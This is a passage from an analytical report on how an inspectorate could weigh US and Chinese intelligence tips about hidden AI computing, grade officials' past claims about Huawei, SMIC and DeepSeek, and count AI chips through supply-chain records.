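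The best-known Chinese example is Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers working for China had entered the networks of several American telecoms companies. The agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. China denies any involvement and no court has tested the accusation, though agencies from a dozen other countries joined a 2025 American advisory about the activity.

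An analyst could use call records to notice that a cooling contractor, an electricity company and a defense office had started to talk to each other, though the records contain nothing about chips. The wiretap information could have shown Beijing which of its own agents the FBI was watching. In an earlier intrusion more closely related to AI, hackers in 2023 read the emails of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the chip export controls. An American government review board linked the hackers to the Chinese state.

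Neither country could count on this kind of access to reveal a training run. The chips in a cluster exchange data over cables inside the building, so someone listening to the outside lines would miss nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that agencies looking for AI computing should aim their collection at AI developers, data centers and chip producers. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a state can suppress the signals such collection depends on. A careful project would use separate networks and leave mostly indirect traces, such as equipment orders and unusual hiring.

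### Human sources

The best-documented insider case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was involved with two technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

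In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a sentence of just under a year.

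Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him. The sanctions add little to what the trial established, because a government can impose them without proving its case in court.

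Ding's conviction is strong evidence that one employee can carry valuable files out of a leading AI company for almost a year. Prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. The case is poor evidence of what Chinese intelligence services can do, because much of his conduct, such as telling investors that he could copy and improve Google's system, fits a man who wanted to start his own company. The files would also have been more useful for building a cluster than for monitoring one, since they described Google's machines and software, not which systems Google was training.

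In two leaks from chip makers in Asia, as in Ding's case, courts convicted the people or the company that took the secrets, and a role for the Chinese state was either unproven or not the question before the court. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing memory-chip secrets from the American company Micron. Engineers had brought the secrets from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and UMC was working on a project for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with state backing. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. In February 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

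Most of the public evidence about American sources in China concerns their loss. In 2017 The New York Times reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. In 2025 the agency published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to contact it. Such videos cost little to make, so they do not prove that the agency is short of sources. No known case involves an American informant inside a Chinese AI laboratory.

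Some features of AI make recruiting and surveillance easier. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to follow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that enforce agreed rules, suggests that agencies would watch for sudden changes in researchers' behavior. It also suggests monitoring factories that a state could convert into data centers, and companies that look like fronts.

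China would find it easier than the United States to notice such changes. American researchers publish under their own names and announce new jobs online, so it would be noticeable if a team went quiet. Chinese researchers also publish a great deal, but they are harder for Americans to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

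### Does the United States see more?

How the United States and China compare in their ability to see each other's AI depends on whether a tip to the inspectorate is about a building, a training run or work inside a laboratory.

Suppose the refrigerated warehouse with 20,000 H100-equivalents is on Chinese territory. American satellites could photograph its cooling equipment and show whether the fans were running. If the site used Huawei chips, it would draw about 40 megawatts. Sales records or a tracker might connect some chips to a buyer, and an informant might confirm the rest.

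Chinese analysts could photograph an American warehouse in the same way, and they would often have permits to compare with the pictures. A government that wanted to hide a site would probably avoid the permits by putting it on a military base or under a classified contract, so openness helps Beijing least with these sites, which matter most. It still helps somewhat, because most ordinary American data centers leave a paper trail and a large row of chillers without one is suspicious. In China, many ordinary sites also have little public paperwork, so an American analyst can infer much less from its absence.

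A training run is much harder to see than a building. A satellite may show that a data center's machines are working, but not whether they are training a new system or answering customers' questions. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing without something like a requirement to identify the customers who rent it. Beijing faces a similar obstacle because American AI companies' contracts to rent computing are often secret.

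Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose details of their training runs, and Chinese companies are not always more secretive than American ones. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the number of chips it had used to train its V3 system, 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and the hours they had run. OpenAI had declined to publish such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Neither government is publicly known to have caught the other hiding a particular training run. Doing so would probably require an informant or access to the operator's own network.

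Work inside a laboratory leaves the fewest outside traces, especially since researchers can test many new ideas on a few chips. Human sources matter most here. The public cases involve people taking information from American and allied companies to China, which suggests that China has better access. But what the two countries publish is also most biased here, because China would be unlikely to publicize an American spy in one of its laboratories.

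The claim that the United States sees more is probably right about advanced chips bound for China. It is doubtful about buildings, where China gets much of the information it needs for free, and public evidence does not support it for training runs or laboratory work. Even where the United States sees more, it has often misestimated Chinese capabilities from what it saw, and those errors are part of its record as an accuser.

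The difference in openness would also affect the evidence each country could offer. A Chinese tip about an American site could include a permit number and a photograph that the inspectorate's staff could check in an afternoon. An American tip about a Chinese site would more often rest on an intercept or an informant that Washington was unwilling to reveal. Analysts who trusted whichever tip had better documents would favor China even if it were no more honest than the United States.

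### Allies and other states

Allies mainly extend the legal reach of the United States. The servers in the Lui case allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore, where American agents cannot search a warehouse on their own authority. In September 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also hold the records of companies that make chips and chip-making machines. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepts with the United States under a long-standing arrangement.

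Because of that sharing, Britain may be repeating the same intercept when it confirms an American tip, and an inspectorate could mistake one source for two. China has fewer partners that could help it. Russia has its own satellites and spies but no important place in the AI chip trade.

Other states can do roughly what Epoch AI does, since anyone can buy satellite images and read American permits. They can also buy analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model based partly on such images. Most of these states lack chip sales records, interception systems and informants, so they could help confirm that a building is a data center but could rarely tell what it was computing. A smaller state can do better against a neighbor, as Israel did when it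 discovered a secret Syrian nuclear reactor and bombed it in 2007. Few states have as strong a reason to focus on the United States or China.

Public evidence understates what both countries' intelligence services can do. Agencies hide their successes, and most publicly known cases come from failures, such as a leaked document, a careless smuggler or a detected hacker. The confidence ratings below therefore describe how well the public evidence supports each comparison, and secret abilities could change any of them.

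| Source | American strengths | Chinese strengths | Main gaps | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Very sharp images; can see whether cooling equipment is running | Large commercial and military fleets; can also buy aerial photographs of American sites | Neither can see what the machines are computing | High for large, undisguised sites; low for hidden ones |
| Public records | Some Chinese announcements and local government filings | Permits, tax agreements, company reports and local press | Little use against a site that a government is hiding | High that China has the advantage |
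| Chip trade and payments | Sales records, trackers, bank records and allied prosecutors | Totals from company reports; no comparable hold on the chip supply | The American trail often ends before the Chinese building | High that the United States has the advantage |
| Intercepts and network access | Past access to Huawei's servers | Reported access to American telecoms networks and government email | Current access is unknown; a careful project can isolate its networks | Low |
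| Human sources | Little public evidence since the losses of 2010 to 2012 | Insiders have taken secrets from American, Korean and Taiwanese companies | State direction is often unproven; American successes would stay secret | Moderate that people leak to China; low on which service has better sources |

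## Checking an accuser's record on Chinese chips and AI

An inspectorate that receives an American tip about a Chinese data center may never see the intercept or informant behind it, but it can compare American officials' past claims about Chinese technology with what later emerged. Since 2022, officials, analysts and chip companies have made many public claims about what China could build, and several can now be checked.

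### How to grade a past claim

The grader first records the claim as the source made it, including the date, the speaker, the evidence and exactly what the speaker was counting. "Huawei will make 200,000 chips" could refer to every AI chip Huawei sells, only its best model, or only chips made entirely in China, and the correct number is different for each.

The grader then needs a later count that is better than the original claim and does not derive from it. For quantities, a convenient measure of error is

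error = log₂(claim ÷ later count)

An exact estimate scores 0, one that is twice too high scores +1, and one that is four times too low scores −2. The logarithm treats doubling and halving as errors of equal size, which a percentage does not. The average of a source's errors shows which way it leans, and the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, shows how far off it usually is. The grader needs both, because a source that was once four times too low and once four times too high has an average error of zero even though both estimates were far off.

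Claims with no reliable later count stay open and do not enter the average. A claim that something exists is either right or wrong. If the source attaches probabilities to such claims, the grader can check whether those it called 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time, but this takes many claims. A source that is right only half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row.

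### The processor in Huawei's phone

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of equipment for making 14-nanometer or newer processors. Smaller numbers denote newer generations, which fit more circuits into the same area. Many people in Washington expected the controls to hold SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, near 14 nanometers.

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometer process, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. The Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'* reports that the chip surprised national security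 experts, who had believed China lacked the tools to make it, and that Raimondo said she was equally surprised.

Those experts were wrong by about two generations, even though they had access to better evidence. In July 2022, before the controls, TechInsights had reported finding a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

After the phone appeared, people disagreed about what it meant. A letter from Senator Marco Rubio to the Commerce Department (Rubio 2023) listed the competing explanations: a real breakthrough, an older and uneconomical process, or stockpiled parts. The teardown ruled out a stockpiled processor. SMIC had used older lithography machines, which need more steps for each chip, so the skeptics had reason to doubt that the process was economical.

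Raimondo then told a House hearing that the United States did not have "any evidence that they can manufacture seven-nanometer (chips) at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023). Her statement is hard to grade because it describes the evidence Washington held, and it could have been true even if SMIC was already producing in volume. As a forecast that SMIC would stay small, it looks wrong. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 at nearly 50,000 wafers a month, each wafer being a silicon disc that is cut into many chips. Peng's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* reports that Huawei also led the Chinese phone market that year with 46.7 million sales, though the total does not show how many of those phones contained an advanced chip.

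### Huawei's output of AI chips

Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips, its AI processors, is the best case for grading an accuser's record, because several sources estimated it and later counts are available for comparison.

In May 2025 an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho forecast that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips that year, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The analyst thought only about 30% of the 910C chips, Huawei's best model, worked when they left the factory. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that on June 12 a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, about 200,000, a number the commerce secretary had used. The congressman wanted to know whether it was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered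 Huawei or all Chinese companies. Kessler said the government assessed Huawei's Ascend production capacity for the year to be "at or below 200,000".

The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Measured against 800,000, the government's error is −2, a fourfold underestimate, and Mizuho's is about −0.2.

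Kessler's error may be smaller, depending on which chips he was counting. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites people who told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, so if Kessler meant only the 910C, his error shrinks to about −0.6. He may also have meant only chips made wholly in China. Much of Huawei's 2025 output used a stockpile of dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that TSMC had made in Taiwan and that had reached Huawei despite export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says Ascend production would have been much lower without them. Kessler's reported remarks don't make clear which chips he meant, so a careful grader would record the range of possible errors.

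SemiAnalysis came closest, with a projection of 805,000 reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The projection may be slightly less accurate than it appears, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data for other parts of its Huawei model and the two may share sources for this part.

By December 2025 American officials had reversed their view and concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, including only about 430,000 910Cs. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.1 million high-end chips from all Chinese vendors together, with Huawei making a little over half. If "a few million" means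 three million, the officials' figure was too high by a factor of at least two (+1), although capacity can exceed output and the 2026 figures are themselves estimates.

### DeepSeek's costs and chips

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip hours for the final training run of V3, which cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The company said the sum left out earlier research and experiments, but in January 2025 many headlines presented it as the cost of building the model, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day.

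An inspector can check a figure like this for consistency. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with 37 billion of the model's internal numbers active for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active number per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10^24 operations in the reported hours, so they would have run at about a third of that speed, which is plausible. The check supports the reported hours but doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek owned.

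Americans made much larger claims about those other chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of export controls. He offered no evidence. A week later SemiAnalysis also put the total at about 50,000, but said most were H800s and H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China, and only about 10,000 were H100s. In April a House committee on China reported a total of more than 60,000 with a similar breakdown. An inspectorate should not treat these as three independent sources until it knows where each got its number.

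In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it also owned some A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but it has never published an inventory, and no outsider has counted its chips. Its cost claim and the rival claims about its stock therefore remain unresolved. Both sides had reason to distort the truth. DeepSeek could not safely admit to owning any smuggled chips, and a large hidden stock would have made its success less embarrassing for American companies.

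### A Chinese machine for extreme-ultraviolet lithography

In April 2025 Christophe Fouquet, the head of ASML, said China would need "many, many years" to develop extreme-ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, before Fouquet spoke, with help from former ASML engineers. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on the Reuters report, says the machine was producing extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

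Fouquet's forecast may still prove right. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own machines before 2030. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed a prototype light source that it said produced more than 15 watts, while commercial production needs roughly 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The startup exhibited the device without switching it on, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that nobody can verify its claim that the device ran continuously for over 100 hours. Korean experts quoted by The Tribune doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them says China made a similar claim about an older type of lithography machine years ago, and that he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

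The case is better evidence about detection than about forecasting. Thousands of engineers worked on the project, and the public learned of the prototype most of a year after it was completed. Western governments may have known earlier and kept quiet.

### How far Chinese models trail

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was two to three years ahead of China in AI. By November he was saying China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put Chinese models three to six months behind, as the Indian magazine Swarajya reported.

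Epoch AI has since measured the gap by combining the results of many tests into one score and calculating how long Chinese models took to match the scores of American ones. In January 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. By that measure, Schmidt's figure was at least ten months too long, and Sacks's was at the short end of the range.

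The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to China's position, but the United States also produces open models, and some Chinese companies keep their best ones closed.

These lags are also estimates, so the grades based on them are less reliable than the grade for Huawei's output. Developers can tune a model to score well on well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Tests of released models also miss systems that companies are holding back, and American companies have held back several in 2026.

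### The claims in one table

A positive number means that the claim overstated China's position, and a negative one that it understated it.

| Claim and date | Source and evidence | What later emerged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC would stay near 14 nanometers (2022–23) | Officials and experts, from the export controls on tools | 7-nanometer chips in a bitcoin miner and a phone | Understated China by about two generations |
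| No evidence of 7-nanometer chips at scale (September 2023) | Raimondo, from a lack of evidence | Large SMIC capacity by 2025, with no direct count of chips | Open, but probably understated China |
| 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (May 2025) | Mizuho analyst's forecast | About 800,000 | −0.2 |
| At most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (June 2025) | Kessler, from an unpublished government assessment | About 800,000, many with TSMC-made dies | −2, or about −0.6 if he meant only the 910C |
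| 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (2025) | SemiAnalysis, from supply-chain data | About 800,000 | About 0, though the later counts may share its data |
| "A few million" 910C chips possible in 2026 (December 2025) | Unnamed officials, after a review of Huawei's systems | Estimates of about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types | +1 or more, provisionally |
| $5.6 million for V3's final run (December 2024) | DeepSeek, from chip hours and a rental price | The hours are plausible, but nobody has audited them | Open |
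| DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s (January 2025) | Wang, with no evidence offered | SemiAnalysis estimated the same total but far fewer H100s | Open |
| "Many, many years" to extreme-ultraviolet machines (April 2025) | Fouquet, from knowledge of the industry | A prototype that makes light but no chips | Open |
| American lead of two to three years (May 2024) | Schmidt's judgment | Average lag of seven months, longest fourteen | Understated China by ten months or more |
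| Chinese models three to six months behind (June 2025) | Sacks, with no published method | Average lag of seven months | Overstated China slightly, if at all |
| Average lag of seven months (January 2026) | Epoch AI, from test scores | No better measure yet | Open |
| Open models four to eight months behind (December 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | No better measure yet | Open |

### Which way the errors run

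Most of the claims with a clear error underestimated China. That does not prove a general habit, because Chinese advances that surprise experts make news, while advances that experts expected but that never arrived usually go unnoticed. Few people outside the industry remember the older lithography machine, for example, which never arrived. A fair grader would collect claims before knowing how they turned out.

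The official estimates of Huawei's output went from four times too low to perhaps twice too high in six months. The two claims concern different years and probably came from different officials, so this could be ordinary disagreement inside a government. But each number suited the policy that officials were defending when it appeared. In June, Kessler was defending export controls to lawmakers who feared China was gaining ground, and a low number suggested the controls worked. In December, President Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), he had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems. A high number supported that view.

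An official's job does not always reveal which way he will lean, because someone who runs a program has reason to show both that it works and that the danger is large enough to justify more money and powers. Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Two weeks after reassuring the House, Raimondo told a Senate committee that reports of the phone chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls, according to Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone incredibly disturbing* (2023).

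A claim that China is strong can serve opposite policies. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes one camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that wants tighter controls because the American lead may be short-lived. The other camp includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argues that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips. Either camp could quote a high estimate of Huawei's output. The grader should therefore note what the speaker was asking for at the time and check whether the error favored that request.

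Private analysts estimated Huawei's output much better than officials did, but one comparison is not enough to establish a rule. Analysts have an incentive to be accurate because their clients pay for it, but some also argue for a policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping export controls, treated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, "double the highest public estimates". Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had already published figures at or near that level, though the paper may have been counting only the best chips.

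Companies have a stake in the markets they talk about. Nvidia's Huang, whose company wanted to keep selling to China, said in April 2025 that China was right behind the United States in AI. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. IDC's count for 2025 had Nvidia ahead there, with 2.2 million chips to Huawei's 812,000. Nvidia's sales in China have since shrunk, so Xu may be right about 2026.

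An official claim can also be weaker evidence than its source suggests. In December 2025 Sacks cited news reports when he said that China was rejecting the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). An inspectorate that treated his statement as American intelligence, separate from those reports, would have counted the same evidence twice.

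### Forecasts and detections

Nearly all the claims that can be graded are forecasts or estimates of totals, but a tip about covert compute is usually a detection, a claim that something is in a particular place now. An analyst forecasting Huawei's output has to guess at factory yields, memory supplies and decisions that managers have not yet made, while an agency reporting a data center needs a photograph or a reliable informant. A government that misjudged Huawei's output by a factor of four may still be right about a building, so the inspectorate should record detections separately from forecasts and estimates.

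The forecasting record does matter for one kind of tip, in which the accuser subtracts the declared number of chips from an estimate of production. Suppose Beijing declared that Huawei had made 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Washington, relying on an estimate of three million, accused it of hiding the rest. If the missing chips were 910Cs, each with about 0.8 of an H100's computing power, they would amount to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for 120 secret sites of 10,000 each. But the estimate could be wrong, and none of those sites might exist. The inspectorate should discount such a tip according to the accuser's past errors about production.

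Detections are also easier to check when other people can repeat them. TechInsights was right about SMIC in 2022 and 2023, and any rival could have bought the same machine or phone and opened it. The claim about the prototype lithography machine rests on people who spoke to Reuters, and later articles mostly repeat it, so they add little corroboration.

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law barred from sale to China, and that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the US government got this information. The claim names a company, a type of chip and a region, which makes it the closest thing on the public record to a tip about hidden AI computing. Nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted it, so it is not yet evidence for or against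 the reliability of American detections.

Trade statistics give an outsider more to check. Nanos, Patel and Sherman claimed in *No Red Flags* (SemiAnalysis, December 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. A mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a machine suggests that many were AI servers.

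The article values the shipments visible in public statistics at about $11 billion in 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.3 gigawatts. The rest of the claim depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that SemiAnalysis sells. The public statistics, which come partly from China's own customs records, are good evidence of a large flow of AI servers into China, but they cannot show which buildings the servers went to.

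A detection record should include misses as well as false alarms. For American claims about Chinese AI sites, there are almost no confirmed cases of either, because no inspector has ever visited a site to check a claim.

### Chinese estimates of American AI

China's intelligence estimates of American AI are secret, and its officials rarely publish figures that a grader could use. In one public example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the American share of the world's computing power in 2022 at 34% and China's at 33%. That count includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so an inspectorate can learn little from it about training capacity.

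Other public Chinese judgments come from industry and state media and mostly concern the gap between the two countries. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. In November a telecom commentator told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time" (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), but neither this view nor Lin's is an official estimate.

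American officials' errors are publicly known partly because legislators ask them for numbers when they testify, and reporters record their answers. China has almost no comparable record of errors, but that does not make its intelligence more accurate. An inspectorate that trusted Washington less because of its known mistakes, without also discounting Beijing's claims, would be rewarding secrecy. Inspectors can use the American record to identify claims that deserve caution, such as production totals offered in support of a trade policy, but not to judge which country is the more reliable accuser.

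An inspectorate could start a fairer record itself. Before the first declarations, each government could submit a sealed estimate of how many covered chips the other held and where its largest sites were. Once inspectors had checked the declarations, they could open the estimates and score both governments in the same way. They would then use the scores to adjust how much each government's tips raised their estimate of the probability of a violation.

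Both governments would have reasons to resist. An accurate estimate would show the rival how much an agency could see, so the agency might submit a deliberately vague one. The scoring would also depend on the states' declarations, so if a state had falsified its own, an accuser that correctly counted a hidden site would look wrong until somebody found the site.

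## Getting supply records from the Netherlands, Taiwan and other chokepoints

An inspectorate could try to count each side's chips itself instead of relying on the rival government's estimate. The few companies that make what AI chips require keep records of what they sold and to whom. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips through this supply chain than into searching for secret data centers, partly because a training run spread over many sites would leave no single large building to find. But companies in countries outside the reference agreement hold most of these records, and they have reasons to keep them private.

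### What each company knows

ASML sells most of the older deep-ultraviolet machines that Chinese factories use for their best chips. The Dutch government has never let it ship its newer extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, but China still accounted for more than a third of the company's sales in 2024. ASML knows where it installed each machine. Because the machines need regular maintenance, its engineers often know whether one is still running and how heavily the factory uses it. An inspector could use this to estimate how many advanced chips a country can make, which would help with a tip about a secret factory but not with one about a warehouse.

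Inspectors could check ASML's account against Japanese toolmakers' sales records. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so if a factory had bought lithography machines but no coating machines, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

TSMC's order books are a more direct record of chips, because each order lists the designer, the design and the number of wafers. TSMC also does most of the world's advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Packaging orders are a better guide to AI chips than wafer orders. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the main kind of advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Phones and ordinary computers used much of the rest of those dies.

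Sales of high-bandwidth memory provide a separate way to estimate chip numbers, without relying on reports from TSMC or Huawei. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in volume, and each chip model uses a fixed number of stacks, so dividing stacks sold by stacks per chip gives a ceiling on the number of chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips at eight stacks each.

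Export-licensing offices in Washington, The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei hold applications that name the buyer, item, quantity and stated use. Smugglers rarely apply, but when they do, investigators can compare the false application with what they find.

### Counting chips from wafers

The basic calculation takes two steps, in which yield is the share of chips that work:

chips made = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

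most that could be hidden = chips made − chips located

Epoch AI collected industry reports that put the capacity of TSMC's packaging lines at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily and the lines ran full, TSMC packaged 600,000 to 690,000 wafers in 2025. In this table, the chips per wafer, the yield and the number located are illustrative.

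| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers packaged in 2025 | 600,000 | 645,000 | 690,000 |
| Chips per wafer (illustrative) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Yield (illustrative) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chips made | 8.1 million | 8.7 million | 9.3 million |
| Chips located (illustrative) | 8.0 million | 8.0 million | 8.0 million |
| Most that could be hidden | 0.1 million | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |

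An uncertainty of 7% either way in the number of wafers means the estimate could be anywhere from 100,000 to 1.3 million chips. Outsiders can't estimate the number of wafers much more precisely than this, but TSMC knows exactly how many it packaged, so this error would disappear if it shared its records.

Yield is harder to determine. In the middle column, each percentage point represents about 97,000 chips, and a company that wanted to divert good chips could report them as scrap. Counting memory would not catch this, because a failed package usually ruins the memory attached to it, so that memory would be reported as scrap too. Inspectors would have to watch the scrap being destroyed or test samples of it.

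An inspector who looked only in data centers would also mistake chips still in test labs, on trucks or with server assemblers for missing ones. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between packaging and sale, which comes to about 1.7 million chips at the rate TSMC had reached by the end of 2025. Unsold stock adds to that number, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

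To refute the tip about the refrigerated warehouse, with its 20,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors using this method would have to account for all but 20,000 of 8.7 million chips, or about 99.8%, and that covers only one year's production. Newer chips each do the work of two or more H100s, so the required share is even higher. Chip accounting can rule out a hidden program of a million chips, but it can almost never rule out a single building.

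A gap in the accounts is also weak evidence of concealment. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. An inspector can still use the gap to decide which company to question, and most open sources provide much less than that.

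### What is left over in Epoch AI's count

The best-known public attempt at this kind of accounting is Epoch AI's ownership count, which Koopmanschap and Barten draw on. It matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to named companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million only to China and 3.36 million to everyone else. An inspector could easily read too much into these numbers.

These figures probably measure computing power rather than the number of chips. They come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data set, which uses H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total near 20 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller.

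Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips rather than tracing them. It starts from the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report, converts it into chips, and divides them among the large buyers using analysts' estimates of each buyer's share. This is a sensible way to learn roughly how much Microsoft or Meta owns, but it cannot show whether a particular batch went missing. An inspectorate with access to sellers' delivery records would instead be tracing actual shipments.

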